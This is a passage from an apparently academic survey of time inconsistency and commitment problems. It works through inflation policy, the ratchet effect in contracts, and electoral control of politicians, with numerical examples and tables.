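Barro and Gordon call the outcomes in the inflation column first best, second best and third best, from top to bottom. In the election models, the first best involves no deception, so in the accounts example it is 4, not 4.5.

A stronger temptation makes the policymaker worse off. If *b* rises to 2, inflation and the loss without commitment both rise to 2, and people still expect the inflation. Barro and Gordon use this to explain why inflation tends to be high in wars and when governments owe a lot of money.

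A policymaker whom nobody believes also does worse by keeping his word. Suppose *b* is again 1 and people expect inflation of 1, but he delivers zero. Prices then rise less than wage contracts allowed for, and the loss is 1, twice the loss from choosing inflation of 1. The voter in the accounts example does not face this problem, because her promise covers only incumbents who open the books. A bad incumbent who doubts her promise keeps them shut, so she is not bound to re-elect him.

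### Sunk decisions and revealed information

Nobody in the inflation example has a hidden type. Stokey emphasizes that the problem can arise even if all households are identical and the government wants only what is best for them. For it to arise, she says, people's current decisions must depend on the policy they expect and must affect others as well as themselves.

A government can want to abandon its plan even if it has learned nothing new about anyone since making it. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) illustrates this with a government that can tax identical consumers on their capital or their labour. Once consumers have saved, a tax on capital can no longer discourage saving, so the government takes all the income from capital before it taxes any labour. Consumers foresee this and save nothing, so the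 government has to raise all its revenue from labour.

The voter's position on election day is similar in one respect, since she already has the benefit of the open books. But that alone does not make her want to break her promise, because she gains from a surprise dismissal only if the challenger is better, whereas a policymaker gains directly from surprise inflation.

The difference comes from what the voter promises. If she had offered a cash bonus for opening the books, she would be in exactly the government's position, because once the books were open she would rather keep the money, even if every politician were identical. Re-electing the incumbent leaves her no worse off when the candidates are equally good, so she has a reason to break that promise only if she learns that the challenger is better.

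The two examples also differ in who distrusts the promise. In the inflation example, everyone does, because any policymaker would be tempted to break it. In the accounts example, a good incumbent can rely on being re-elected, so only a bad one has reason to worry.

Some work on taxes and benefits comes closer to the voter's problem. Bisin and Rampini (2006), in *Markets as beneficial constraints on the government*, study a government that cannot promise to ignore what it has learned from people's earlier tax returns. The prospect of later redistribution may weaken people's incentive to work or save. Bisin and Rampini find that people can be better off with access to anonymous markets, where the government cannot see what they own. Their clearest example is Italians who put their savings in Swiss bank accounts.

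*Social Insurance, Information Revelation, and Lack of Commitment* (Golosov and Iovino, 2021) applies the idea to unemployment insurance. Only the unemployed know whether they have found a job opportunity, and the government has to reward them for admitting it. Once they have, the government no longer needs the reward to get the information, and being better informed makes it more tempted to break its promise. The best system therefore uses a lottery to divide otherwise identical people into two groups, giving one full incentives to reveal their opportunities and the other none. Golosov and Iovino compare the second group to people on disability benefits.

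Keeping the voter ignorant would also work in the accounts example. Suppose an auditor could stop the waste without publishing anything about the incumbent. Both types would open the books to the auditor, and the voter would get her 3. She would have no reason to prefer the challenger, so she could keep her promise as long as she broke ties in favour of keeping it. Her average would be 3 + 1 = 4, the same as with commitment. The remedy is harder to apply to the leader who divides land with insurgents, because voters infer his ability from the division itself, which nobody can hide from them.

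### Rules, delays and conservative bankers

Kydland and Prescott recommend policy rules simple enough for everyone to see when the government breaks them. They suggest that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. If a decision to raise inflation takes two years to take effect, people can adjust their contracts first, so the government gains little by trying to surprise them.

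A government can commit to zero inflation in advance and lose nothing, because that promise does not depend on anything the public does. Voters cannot settle the next election two years early in the same way, since a promise of re-election has to depend on what the incumbent does.

Electorates can bind themselves in other matters. Kydland and Prescott suggest that workers who form a majority might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would then save more, which would raise wages. A court can enforce such a limit by striking down a law that breaks it, but to enforce a promise of re-election it would have to overturn an election.

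The best-known remedy for inflation is to delegate monetary policy. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In Barro and Gordon's formula, such a banker has a higher *a*. If society's *a* is 1 and the banker's is 2, he chooses inflation of ½, people expect ½, and society's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The banker still wants low inflation when the time comes to choose it, so he doesn't have to keep a promise against his own wishes.

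The government still has to leave the central banker alone. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a legislature that complains about its central banker and reappoints him anyway. The legislature would like more inflation now that people have formed their expectations, but it also wants them to expect low inflation next year. Critics replied that the central bank's independence is only apparent, because the government will override the bank whenever the two seriously disagree. Rogoff takes the objection seriously, but answers that changing the law takes time and that surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so somebody in the legislature will usually want to obstruct the change.

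Later history partly supports him. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that very few countries had meaningfully independent central banks in 1985, and that they have since become the norm. He credits them with most of the worldwide fall in inflation, based on its timing across countries, though he accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped. He also describes attacks on central banks from the right and the left, so the protection they get from slow legislatures may not last.

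An electorate has no obvious equivalent of a conservative central banker to appoint. Such a person would have to care more than the voter does about rewarding good conduct, and would therefore keep a bad incumbent because he had opened the books. But that person would have to decide who holds office, so the voter would no longer be choosing her own government. Voters can also break their promise more easily than a legislature can overrule its central banker, because the legislature has to take special action, while voters are already supposed to choose again at an election.

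The nearest substitute would be a voter who dislikes breaking her word. Golosov and Iovino include a similar loss of utility in their model of the government. In the accounts example, the voter gains 1 by replacing a bad incumbent who has opened the books, so her promise would be credible if breaking it lowered her utility by more than 1. But the median voter is not appointed, so she can't be chosen for her preferences as a central banker can.

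### When a fixed rule costs too much

So far the benefit of surprise inflation, *b*, has been the same every year. Barro and Gordon also let it vary. People form their expectations before they know its value, and the policymaker chooses inflation afterwards. Suppose *a* is still 1, and *b* is 0 in three years out of four and 4 in the fourth, perhaps because of a war that the government is struggling to pay for. The average of *b* is still 1.

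| Arrangement | Inflation in a quiet year | Inflation in a crisis year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Best conservative banker | 0 | 3 | −1.125 |
| Best rule that varies with *b* | −1 | 3 | −1.5 |

Discretion now does better than the fixed rule. In Barro and Gordon's model this happens whenever the variance of *b* is greater than the square of its average, and here the variance is 3. The policymaker still causes too much inflation on average, but he can respond to the crisis, which the fixed rule would forbid.

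Rogoff's banker is a compromise between a rule and discretion. In this version of the model, the best banker acts as if *a* were society's value multiplied by 1 + (average of *b*)²/(variance of *b*), which here is 4/3. Without shocks the factor would be infinite, and with very large shocks it would be close to 1. This matches Rogoff's conclusion, from a different model, that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

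The best variable rule makes prices fall in quiet years, which does only harm in those years. The falling prices are worthwhile because they keep expected inflation at zero, so inflation of 3 in a crisis comes as a full surprise. In each quiet year the policymaker would like to skip the falling prices, so this rule also needs commitment.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes avoiding this by giving the central bank a target below the inflation rate society wants. In the example, a banker with society's *a* and a target of −1 would choose −1 in quiet years and 3 in crises without having to promise anything. The lower target cancels the average temptation without changing the response to shocks. The voter's temptation would be harder to cancel this way, because it is 1 with a bad incumbent and 0 with a good one, and she learns which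 she has only from the accounts.

In practice nobody can write down the right response to every event. Halac and Yared make this point about constitutional limits on government spending, and conclude that some discretion may be best. Rogoff notes that in 1960 it would have been difficult to say how monetary policy should deal with an oil shock. He also argues that putting Milton Friedman's rule of constant money growth into the American constitution would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how much payment systems would change.

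One answer is an escape clause, which suspends the rule after a large enough shock. A precise clause will miss some emergencies, and a government can abuse a vague one. Rogoff believes central banks were too slow to use an escape clause in the 2008 financial crisis, and that this made the recession deeper and longer.

Stokey's reason for accepting some rigidity anyway is that hard-to-change rules limit the damage that incompetent, greedy or short-sighted governments can do. In her model, a simple rule can be worth having if short-sighted governments are likely enough to hold power, because it restrains them a lot but changes the policy of far-sighted governments only a little.

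An unbreakable promise of re-election would carry the same risk as a fixed rule. In the accounts example, commitment helps the voter because she gains 3 from the open books and loses only 1 by keeping a bad incumbent. Suppose there is also a one in twenty chance of a crisis before election day that would make a bad incumbent's second term worse by 40. The expected loss from keeping him rises from 1 to 3, which equals the gain from the open books, so the promise is no longer worth anything to her.

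The voter could add an escape clause by promising to re-elect any incumbent who opens the books, except in a crisis. But she would also decide what counts as a crisis, and if the books showed that the incumbent was bad, she would have a reason to declare one.

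## The same problem in contracts: the ratchet effect

If a worker shows that he can do a job quickly, his employer may cut his pay per piece or raise his quota. A worker who expects this works more slowly than he could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. They had the same problem as the bad incumbent in the accounts example, because doing what the principal wanted would have given the principal a reason to treat them worse.

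### From a fixed formula to a free hand

Economists first studied the effect in planned economies. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that produces more today earns a larger bonus but faces harder targets later.

Suppose the enterprise earns a bonus for each unit above its target, and the planner moves next year's target by a share λ of the gap between this year's output and this year's target. One extra unit now raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the enterprise discounts the future at an interest rate *r*, the share of the bonus it really keeps is

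*r* / (*r* + λ).

With λ at one half and *r* at 10 per cent, it keeps only a sixth.

A planner who follows a formula like this never breaks a promise, because the enterprise knows from the start how its targets will move. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought this unrealistic. Planners are free to change their schemes, and a new planner may not feel bound by what the last one announced. Writing down in advance how the scheme should respond to everything the planner might learn is also hard. In their model, the planner therefore chooses a new scheme each period, using what the enterprise's output has revealed.

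In the model, the firm has either high or low productivity, and the planner pays it a bonus per unit. A high-productivity firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as a low-productivity one would. This reduces its profit now but gets it better terms later. It always hides if the bonus is small and never hides if the bonus is large enough. In between, it hides some of the time, so a planner who sees low output can't be sure whether the firm's productivity is low.

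For one simple cost function, Freixas and colleagues work out how large the bonus has to be for the firm always to reveal itself. It must be at least

√(δθ_H / (θ_H − θ_L))

times the value of a unit of output, after allowing for the cost of raising money to pay for it. Here θ_H and θ_L are the two productivities and δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If δ is 0.9 and the better firm is twice as productive, the bonus must be 1.34 times that value. If the better firm is only 10 per cent more productive, it must be 3.15 times. Similar firms are expensive to tell apart because a good one gives up very little by imitating a bad one.

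The planner may therefore pay a higher bonus in the first period than she would if there were no second period. In some cases she does better to offer first-period terms so poor that a low-productivity firm produces nothing, because a high-productivity firm would then have to produce nothing to imitate it.

### A supplier who hides his cost

Suppose a buyer can buy one unit from a supplier in each of two periods. The supplier's cost per unit is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. It is the same in both periods, and only he knows it. The second period counts δ times as much as the first, and δ can be greater than 1 if the second period is longer. A unit is worth 1.8 to the buyer in the first period and 4 in the second, so she would like a high-cost supplier to produce only in the second.

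Without commitment, a buyer who has learned that the supplier's cost is 1 will pay him only 1 in the second period, which leaves him no profit. If he refuses the first order, she concludes that his cost is high and pays him 2 in the second period. That gives him a profit of 1, worth δ when discounted to the first period. To get him to reveal his low cost by accepting the first order, she therefore has to pay him 1 + δ for it, so that he earns δ in the first period instead.

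This works if δ is 0.5. The price is then 1.5, and a high-cost supplier declines because he would lose 0.5 on the order.

If δ is 2, the price has to be 3. A high-cost supplier can now take the 3, spend 2 on making the unit and keep 1. The buyer, thinking his cost is low, offers him 1 for the next unit, and he leaves. Accepting the first order therefore no longer shows that a supplier's cost is low. The same thing happens whenever δ is greater than 1. In that case, a buyer who can only name a price does best to order nothing in the first period and pay 2 in the second.

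Now suppose she can bind herself to pay 2 in the second period, whatever she learns. She offers 1, or very slightly more, for the first unit. A low-cost supplier accepts, because he can reveal his cost without losing his later profit. A high-cost supplier would lose 1 on the first unit and only break even on the second, so he declines. The promise therefore lets her tell the two apart at any δ.

When δ is less than 1, the promise doesn't save the buyer any money, since she pays a low-cost supplier a total of 1 + 2δ, in first-period terms, with or without it. When δ is greater than 1, the promise helps because she can use the price of the second unit to pay him for revealing his cost. A high-cost supplier can't profit from that price, since he would have to make the second unit to receive it.

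The buyer's payoffs at δ = 2 rank in the same order as the voter's in the accounts example:

| What happens to the promise to pay 2 in the second period | Buyer's total with a low-cost supplier | Buyer's total with a high-cost supplier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier believes it, she keeps it | 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4.4 |
| The supplier believes it, she breaks it | 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5.4 |
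| The supplier doesn't believe it | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |

In both examples the reward comes after the agent has revealed what he is like, when the principal would rather withhold it. The voter is in a worse position than the buyer, who can pay immediately when δ is small. If the voter could pay an incumbent slightly more than 1 in cash when he opened the books, even a bad incumbent would open them without any promise of re-election.

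However, a supplier suffers if the buyer learns that he is good at his job, while an incumbent suffers if the voter learns that he is bad at his. Laffont and Tirole draw a similar contrast with a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which a manager's future pay depends on what competing employers think of him. Holmström's manager tries to prove that he is efficient, while Laffont and Tirole's may try to prove that he is inefficient. The leader who keeps too much land to look able is closer to Holmström's manager.

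### Why some concealment remains

Laffont and Tirole study a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. She can see what the project costs, but not the firm's underlying efficiency or how hard its manager works. Efficiency can take any value within a range. If the regulator could commit, she would offer the same scheme twice and ignore what she had learned in the first period. If she can't commit, no first-period scheme will make every firm reveal its efficiency.

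To see why, suppose every firm revealed its underlying cost by producing at a different cost from the others. The regulator would then know exactly how little she could pay each one, and none would make a profit in the second period. Now suppose one firm imitates a neighbour whose underlying cost is 0.01 higher. Because the firm was already making its best choice for the first period, it loses only roughly the square of a small step away from that choice, or about 0.0001. In the second period the regulator thinks the firm is less efficient than it is, so the firm can save 0.01 of effort, which is far more than it lost unless δ is tiny.

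The regulator could pay more for low costs to discourage this. But the less efficient neighbour would then imitate the more efficient firm, collect the higher payment and quit before the second period, just as the high-cost supplier does when δ is 2. Laffont and Tirole attribute their result to this option to quit. If the neighbour had to stay, it would be worse off in the second period for having looked too efficient.

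With only two types, full revelation can be possible, as it is for the supplier when δ is less than 1. But as the number of types within the range grows, the costs that firms would have to choose to reveal themselves become impossibly extreme. Some firms with different efficiencies therefore produce at the same cost, which economists call pooling. Leaders of different abilities in the land model also pool when they all just meet the re-election standard. Laffont and Tirole show that when firms are nearly alike, any scheme that beats a single cost target for everyone also involves a great deal of pooling. They could not prove that the single target is best. Under a single target, the least efficient managers have to work hardest, some of them harder than they would if the regulator knew everything.

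Economists usually simplify contract problems with the revelation principle. It holds that whatever a principal can achieve with a complicated contract, she can also achieve by asking the agent his type and giving him no reason to lie. This requires her to commit to how she will use his answer. If she can later use an honest answer against him, he may have a reason to lie.

In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) show that part of the principle still holds. The principal can still simply ask the agent his type, and honesty is still one of his best replies, though he may sometimes lie. The possibility of a lie leaves her uncertain about his type, which affects what she will want to offer him next. The result holds for a single agent, but a working-paper version indicates that it doesn't extend to several.

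*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) puts a device between the principal and the agent so that the agent can always report his type honestly. He reports privately to the device, which then announces what he has to do and how likely he is to be of each type. The principal learns nothing else, so designing the contract includes choosing how much she learns. The probabilities have to be correct, and her later offer has to be the best one for her given those probabilities.

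The buyer could use such a device when δ is 2. Suppose she pays 0.5 to any supplier who signs a binding contract for the first period, plus 1 if a go-between orders a unit from him. The supplier tells the go-between his cost. The go-between always places an order if the cost is 1, and tosses a coin if it is 2. The buyer sees only whether there was an order.

After an order, the probability that the supplier's cost is low is two thirds. If the buyer pays 2 in the second period, she gets 4 − 2 = 2 for certain. If she offers 1, she gets 3 two times out of three, which also averages 2. She is therefore willing to pay 2, so a low-cost supplier loses nothing later by working now. He makes 0.5 in the first period whether he lies or not. A high-cost supplier breaks even on average if he is honest and loses if he isn't. The buyer pays 0.5 every time and gains 0.8 on an order three times out of four,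 which raises her average from 4 to 4.1, still short of the 4.4 she would get with commitment.

The coin toss makes a high-cost supplier work when his unit costs more than it is worth, but it stops the buyer from learning too much. The lottery that Golosov and Iovino found in unemployment insurance also limits what the government learns. In Doval and Skreta's own example, a seller of a durable good can do better by rationing it than by posting prices.

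*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) treats some pooling as the established result when the principal can't commit. The connection with time inconsistency is formal. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) show that the seller's problem is related to a game that a person plays against her own later selves, and use the solution of one to solve the other.

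### Breaking a contract and rewriting one

If the buyer promises a low-cost supplier a price of 2 and then pays him 1, she breaks the contract. He loses what she gains, so he would not agree to the change, and a court could make her pay the full price.

Some contracts fail even when a court would enforce them perfectly, because both sides later want to change them. Suppose the buyer signs a contract to pay 1 in each period and never to buy from anyone who turns down the first order. If only high-cost suppliers turn it down, the buyer knows in the second period that a supplier who did so has a cost of 2. The unit is worth 4 to her, so both gain if they cancel the contract and agree on a price between 2 and 4. A low-cost supplier who foresees this also turns down the first order, hoping for the higher price.

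*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes a similar problem between a firm and its insurer. Their contract makes the firm employ too few people in the second period, which helps to keep it honest about its circumstances in the first. But once the firm's first-period employment has revealed those circumstances, both sides would rather drop the restriction. If the firm expects this to happen, the restriction no longer gives it a reason to be honest.

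A voter who promises an incumbent a second term may want to remove him if he turns out to be bad. He wants the second term and wouldn't release her from the promise, so a court that could enforce it would solve her problem. A threat to remove a good incumbent who misbehaves can fail for a different reason, because the voter and the incumbent may both be happy to drop the threat on election day.

Some contracts can be broken, but the party that breaks them faces a penalty. In the supplier example, a penalty of more than 1 in the second period would make the buyer's promise credible, because she saves only 1 by breaking it, but the supplier has to know about the penalty. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), principals face different penalties that agents can't see, so an agent has to guess the penalty from the offer. All principals then offer the terms that would suit the one with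 the mildest penalty. This result is bad for a voter who would hate to break her word, because incumbents can't see how strongly she feels.

### Do people really hold back?

In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when firms and workers faced no competition. The effects almost vanished with competition, whether it favoured firms or workers. Unlike a worker with other offers, who can leave if his employer demands too much, an incumbent can't take his record to another electorate.

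Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people piece rates for a real task and also found strong evidence that workers restricted output. Cardella and Depew compared judging workers individually with judging them as a group, where each worker has less influence on the new terms. They report that the ratchet effect re-emerged when workers could communicate.

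Company records are harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) shows that the tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect when there is none. Experiments inside firms avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers decide who faces which terms.

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reports an experiment in a tree-planting company. Planters normally know their pay per tree before they start on a piece of land, and the firm sticks to it. This time, the manager told them that he hadn't had time to inspect the land properly. They would start at 16 cents a tree, and he would raise the rate, with back pay, if they planted fewer trees in the first two or three days than they had on similar land. In fact, he had chosen land with the same planting conditions. The planters didn't know that they were in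 an experiment.

After allowing for the weather, output fell by 359 trees per planter per day, or 19 per cent. On a small block, where 15 planters expected to work for five days, it fell by 265 trees, or about 15 per cent. On a large block, where eight planters expected to stay for ten days, it fell by 571 trees. Bellemare and Shearer give this fall as 39.6 per cent in their results and 30 per cent in their introduction. It is 31 per cent of the average of 1,821 trees on the comparison land.

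The difference between the blocks fits the theory, since planters who would be there longer (a larger δ) had more to gain from a higher rate. But there were only two blocks, and the crews were small. The manager had also told the planters, in effect, that slow work would get them a raise. When he raised the rate to 20 cents, they still planted no more than they had at 16 cents on the comparison land. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have been afraid to show that they had been holding back.

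A much larger experiment found almost no ratchet effect. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, studied a warehouse that paid bonuses for beating target speeds. In the 2023 version of the study, they randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. One group knew that their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 would make up half of their target for weeks 7 to 9. The others knew that their targets for those weeks wouldn't depend on their own speed.

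The first group worked only 0.1 per cent more slowly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 per cent slower to 1.0 per cent faster. The researchers' model predicted that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5 per cent. These workers did care about money, since output had risen by about 12.5 per cent when the firm first introduced bonuses. A second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, used targets based on group output. Workers had much longer to learn how the scheme worked, but they still slowed down by only about 1 per cent.

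Abeler and colleagues then tested the same kind of pay scheme online, where workers had no reason to fear dismissal. Workers again responded little to the complicated version, but in a simpler version they held back almost as much as the model predicted. When the researchers asked for the best strategy, 19 per cent of workers with the complicated scheme mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44 per cent of those with the simple one.

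An agent who doesn't foresee the ratchet behaves as if he believed the promise, and the principal gets the benefit without having to keep it. The warehouse results are weak evidence that politicians would make the same mistake. The workers had to work out how their current speed would affect a later bonus through a formula, while an incumbent mainly has to ask whether voters will still want him once they know what he is like. The warehouse had also announced its formula in advance, as in Weitzman's model, so the trials tested whether workers understood a rule and didn't show how people respond to an employer who is free to change it.

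## Why the promise can be kept when all politicians are alike

The voter in the accounts example wants to break her promise because she learns from the open books that a challenger would serve her better. If all politicians had the same abilities and tastes, nothing the incumbent did could show her that. Two of the earliest formal models of electoral control assume that politicians are alike in this way. The politicians in these models are self-interested, and the voter's only problem is how to get them to act in her interest.

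### Barro's spending limit

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, studied an office holder who wants to spend more than the public does because he profits from public spending, for instance by overpaying contractors who then contribute to his campaign. Voters can see how much he spends and re-elect him only if he stays within a limit.

The limit has to leave him enough profit to make another term worth having. Suppose *m* is the most he could take in one term, and his salary equals what he would earn outside politics. If he ignores the limit, he takes *m* now and loses office. If he respects it, he takes a smaller amount *x* now and *m* in the next term, after which he plans to retire. He respects the limit if

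*m* − *x* ≤ *m*e^(−*rτ*),

where *r* is the interest rate and *τ* is the length of a term. Voters must therefore leave him at least a share 1 − e^(−*rτ*) of what he could take. At 5 per cent interest, this is 18 per cent with four-year terms and just under 10 per cent with two-year terms. The share is the same for a politician who wants to serve many more terms, because each later limit leaves him no better off than if he took everything that term and left.

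The last term is the weak point, because a politician who is about to retire can't be punished by losing re-election and so takes the full *m*. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, points out that voters who know this will refuse to re-elect anyone to a final term. The politician then has nothing to gain from behaving well in the term before, so voters won't re-elect him to that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier term, so voters lose control from the start. Barro recognises part of this problem in a footnote, where he writes that voters lose some of their control over performance if they weigh how much longer each candidate wants to serve. For voters to keep the promise, politicians therefore have to be alike in how long they expect to stay, as well as in ability and taste.

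Barro suggests that parties could discipline retiring politicians by offering later appointments to those who behave well. Ferejohn removes the last term by assuming that the game never ends, and suggests thinking of the competitors as parties.

### Ferejohn's performance standard

Effort is also hidden in Ferejohn's model. At the start of each term the incumbent sees his productivity, θ, which depends on events outside his control, and then chooses his effort, *a*. The voter sees only his performance, *a*θ, so she can't tell how much of it is due to effort. Productivity changes at random from term to term, with the same odds for every politician, so it is not a type.

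Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a term in office gives the incumbent a payoff of 1 minus his effort. The next term counts δ = 0.9 times as much as this one, and a politician who loses office never returns.

The voter says she will re-elect him if his performance reaches *K*. To get there he needs effort of *K*/θ. Any more would earn him nothing, and any less would be wasted, so he either just meets the standard or does nothing at all. If *V* is the value to him of starting another term in office, he meets the standard when

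*K*/θ ≤ δ*V*, or equivalently θ ≥ θ\* = *K*/(δ*V*).

The incumbent's chance of re-election is 1 − θ\*, so average performance per term is *K*(1 − *K*/(δ*V*)). If the voter takes δ*V* as given, her best standard is *K* = δ*V*/2. A higher standard makes too many incumbents give up, and a lower one gets too little effort from those who would have worked harder. At the best standard, the cut-off θ\* is 0.5 and the incumbent has an even chance of staying.

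The value of office depends in turn on how hard he will have to work to keep it. With a constant standard,

*V* = 1 + δ*V*(1 − θ\* + θ\* ln θ\*),

where the last term is what he can expect from later terms after subtracting the cost of the effort that wins him re-election. At θ\* = 0.5 this makes *V* about 1.160 and the standard about 0.522. An incumbent with productivity 0.8 needs effort of 0.65 to reach it, which is worth his while because staying in office is worth 1.04 to him. At productivity 0.4 he would need 1.31, so he does nothing and loses office.

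Only unlucky incumbents lose, and the voter knows it. She also knows that any other politician would have given up in the same circumstances.

This incumbent, unlike the bad one in the accounts example, can count on re-election if he does what the voter asks, so he works harder when the office is worth more to him. With these costs, doubling the value of office doubles both the standard and the voter's payoff. Ferejohn also finds that the voter does worse if a defeated party can expect to return when its successor fails, as in a two-party system, because the party then loses less by being defeated.

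### Why the voter follows the standard

Ferejohn assumes that voters cannot commit to a voting rule in advance. They can use only rules that they will still be willing to follow at the election, which excludes threats they would not carry out.

His standard passes this test because the voter doesn't care who wins. By election day she already has whatever the incumbent produced, and voting him out can't increase it. His replacement has the same abilities and tastes and will face the same standards. If she departs from her rule once, future office holders will behave as they would have anyway. In the accounts example, *d*, her loss from keeping an incumbent she would like to replace, is zero. She is therefore willing to reward an incumbent who met the standard and to dismiss one who didn't.

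The same argument works for any other standard. The voter would be equally willing to re-elect everyone, re-elect no one, or demand 0.3 in odd terms and 0.6 in even ones. Gieczewski and Li (2023) note that every sequence of standards is compatible with equilibrium. The best equilibrium therefore gives the voter as much as she could get by committing to a sequence of standards at the outset.

But this also allows bad equilibria. If incumbents expect the voter to re-elect them whatever they do, they do nothing, and she has no reason to vote otherwise. *Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025) reports a remark by Duggan and Martinelli that committing to a rule in such a model amounts to selecting an equilibrium. The model shows that incumbents could expect the voter to apply a good standard, but it doesn't explain why they would expect that standard rather than a useless one.

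### Why the standard should fall over time

Ferejohn concluded that the voter should use the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li found a mistake in his derivation. When he chose the standard for a given term, he treated the value of staying in office as fixed in every term. But that value depends on later standards. A more lenient standard in the second term makes re-election more attractive, so the incumbent works harder in the first.

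Lowering *K* slightly from Ferejohn's standard reduces what successful incumbents produce but raises the number who succeed, and the two effects cancel. So if the voter lowers the second-term standard a little, she loses almost nothing in that term and makes a definite gain in the first. Gieczewski and Li prove that the best sequence of standards is not constant whenever defeated politicians cannot return.

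With linear costs and evenly spread productivity, the first cut-off is still 0.5, because no earlier term exists for it to affect. The second cut-off solves

1 − 2θ + ¼ ln θ = 0.

Here 1 − 2θ measures how much a slightly higher standard would add to performance in the second term, and ¼ ln θ, which is negative, measures how much it would subtract from performance in the first. The two sum to zero at 0.379, the second cut-off. The third cut-off is lower, at 0.338, because leniency in the third term encourages effort in two earlier terms. The cut-offs keep falling towards 0.318, the solution of 1 − 2θ + θ ln θ = 0.

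The standards and average performance below follow from their formulas when office is worth 1 and δ is 0.9.

| Term | Standard | Productivity cut-off | Chance of re-election | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.591 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.295 |
| Second | 0.467 | 0.379 | 62% | 0.290 |
| Third | 0.423 | 0.338 | 66% | 0.280 |
| Fourth | 0.408 | 0.324 | 68% | 0.276 |
| Long run | 0.401 | 0.318 | 68% | 0.273 |
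| Every term, under Ferejohn's constant standard | 0.522 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.261 |

The voter asks for more than Ferejohn's standard in the first term and less in all later ones. In the long run she asks for 0.401 instead of 0.522, but her average payoff per term is higher because about 68 per cent of incumbents meet the lower standard and only half would meet the higher one. Her total discounted payoff is 2.78 instead of 2.61.

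The voter could get much of that gain with a constant standard. By the same formulas, the best constant standard is about 0.43, which would give her 2.75. Ferejohn's standard is therefore too strict even for a voter who has to keep it the same.

Terms in the table are numbered from the start of the game, not from when the incumbent took office, so a newcomer who wins at the end of the third term faces the fourth term's standard of 0.408. This follows from Ferejohn's assumption that the voter looks only at the date and current performance. Ramos and his co-authors relax that assumption by letting her use the incumbent's whole record.

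Gieczewski and Li compare the falling standard to "democratic fatigue", in which politicians become less accountable over time. In the model, voters plan from the start to lower the standard, and they are better off for it. Someone who watched only the later terms, however, would see incumbents doing less and being re-elected more often, and might conclude that voters were losing control over them.

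### The promise of leniency

The falling standard creates a second time inconsistency, unrelated to learning about the incumbent. The voter promises to be lenient in the second term so that the incumbent will work harder in the first. Once the first term is over, she already has the benefit of that extra work and would like to raise the standard again.

Suppose the voter could change her promised standard at the start of the second term, and the incumbent still expected leniency from the third term on. Staying in office would be worth 1.233 to him, so her best standard would be half of that, about 0.616, instead of the 0.467 she promised. Her average payoff in that term would rise from 0.290 to 0.308.

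An incumbent who knows that the voter can choose again each term will not believe that she will be lenient later. Gieczewski and Li model this by letting the voter announce a standard at the start of each term and bind herself to it for that term only. They look for a Markov equilibrium, in which her choice depends only on what still affects future payoffs. She then faces the same problem every term. She takes the value of staying in office as given and sets the standard at half of it, which again gives a constant standard of 0.522 and a total of 2.61.

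Ferejohn's solution is therefore correct for a voter who can commit for one term, but he meant to study one who could not commit at all. Gieczewski and Li say the same of Barro's constant limit.

Later standards affect the incumbent's present effort, so the voter cannot divide her problem into this term and all later ones. Ferejohn makes that division to defend the constant standard, arguing that she faces the same choice each time. The mistake resembles the one that Kydland and Prescott found in economic planning.

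The voter's payoffs also have a familiar ranking. She would get 2.95 in total if incumbents kept believing in leniency while she went back to 0.591 every term. She gets 2.78 if they believe in it and she keeps her promise, and 2.61 if they don't believe in it.

The voter's power to announce a new standard undermines her promise. If she can only vote, she is indifferent about whom to elect on election day, so the falling standard is an equilibrium and she can get the 2.78. If she can also change what the incumbent expects by announcing a new standard at the start of a term, she is no longer indifferent, because the new standard changes how hard he works.

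This makes the better equilibrium difficult to defend. To reach it, voters and incumbents must settle on one of the possible sequences of standards. If campaigns or public debate let them do that in the first term, they could use the same means to settle on a different sequence in the second, when voters would prefer one. The constant standard of 0.522 does not have this problem, because a voter who reconsiders it each term chooses it again.

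### How much exact indifference can bear

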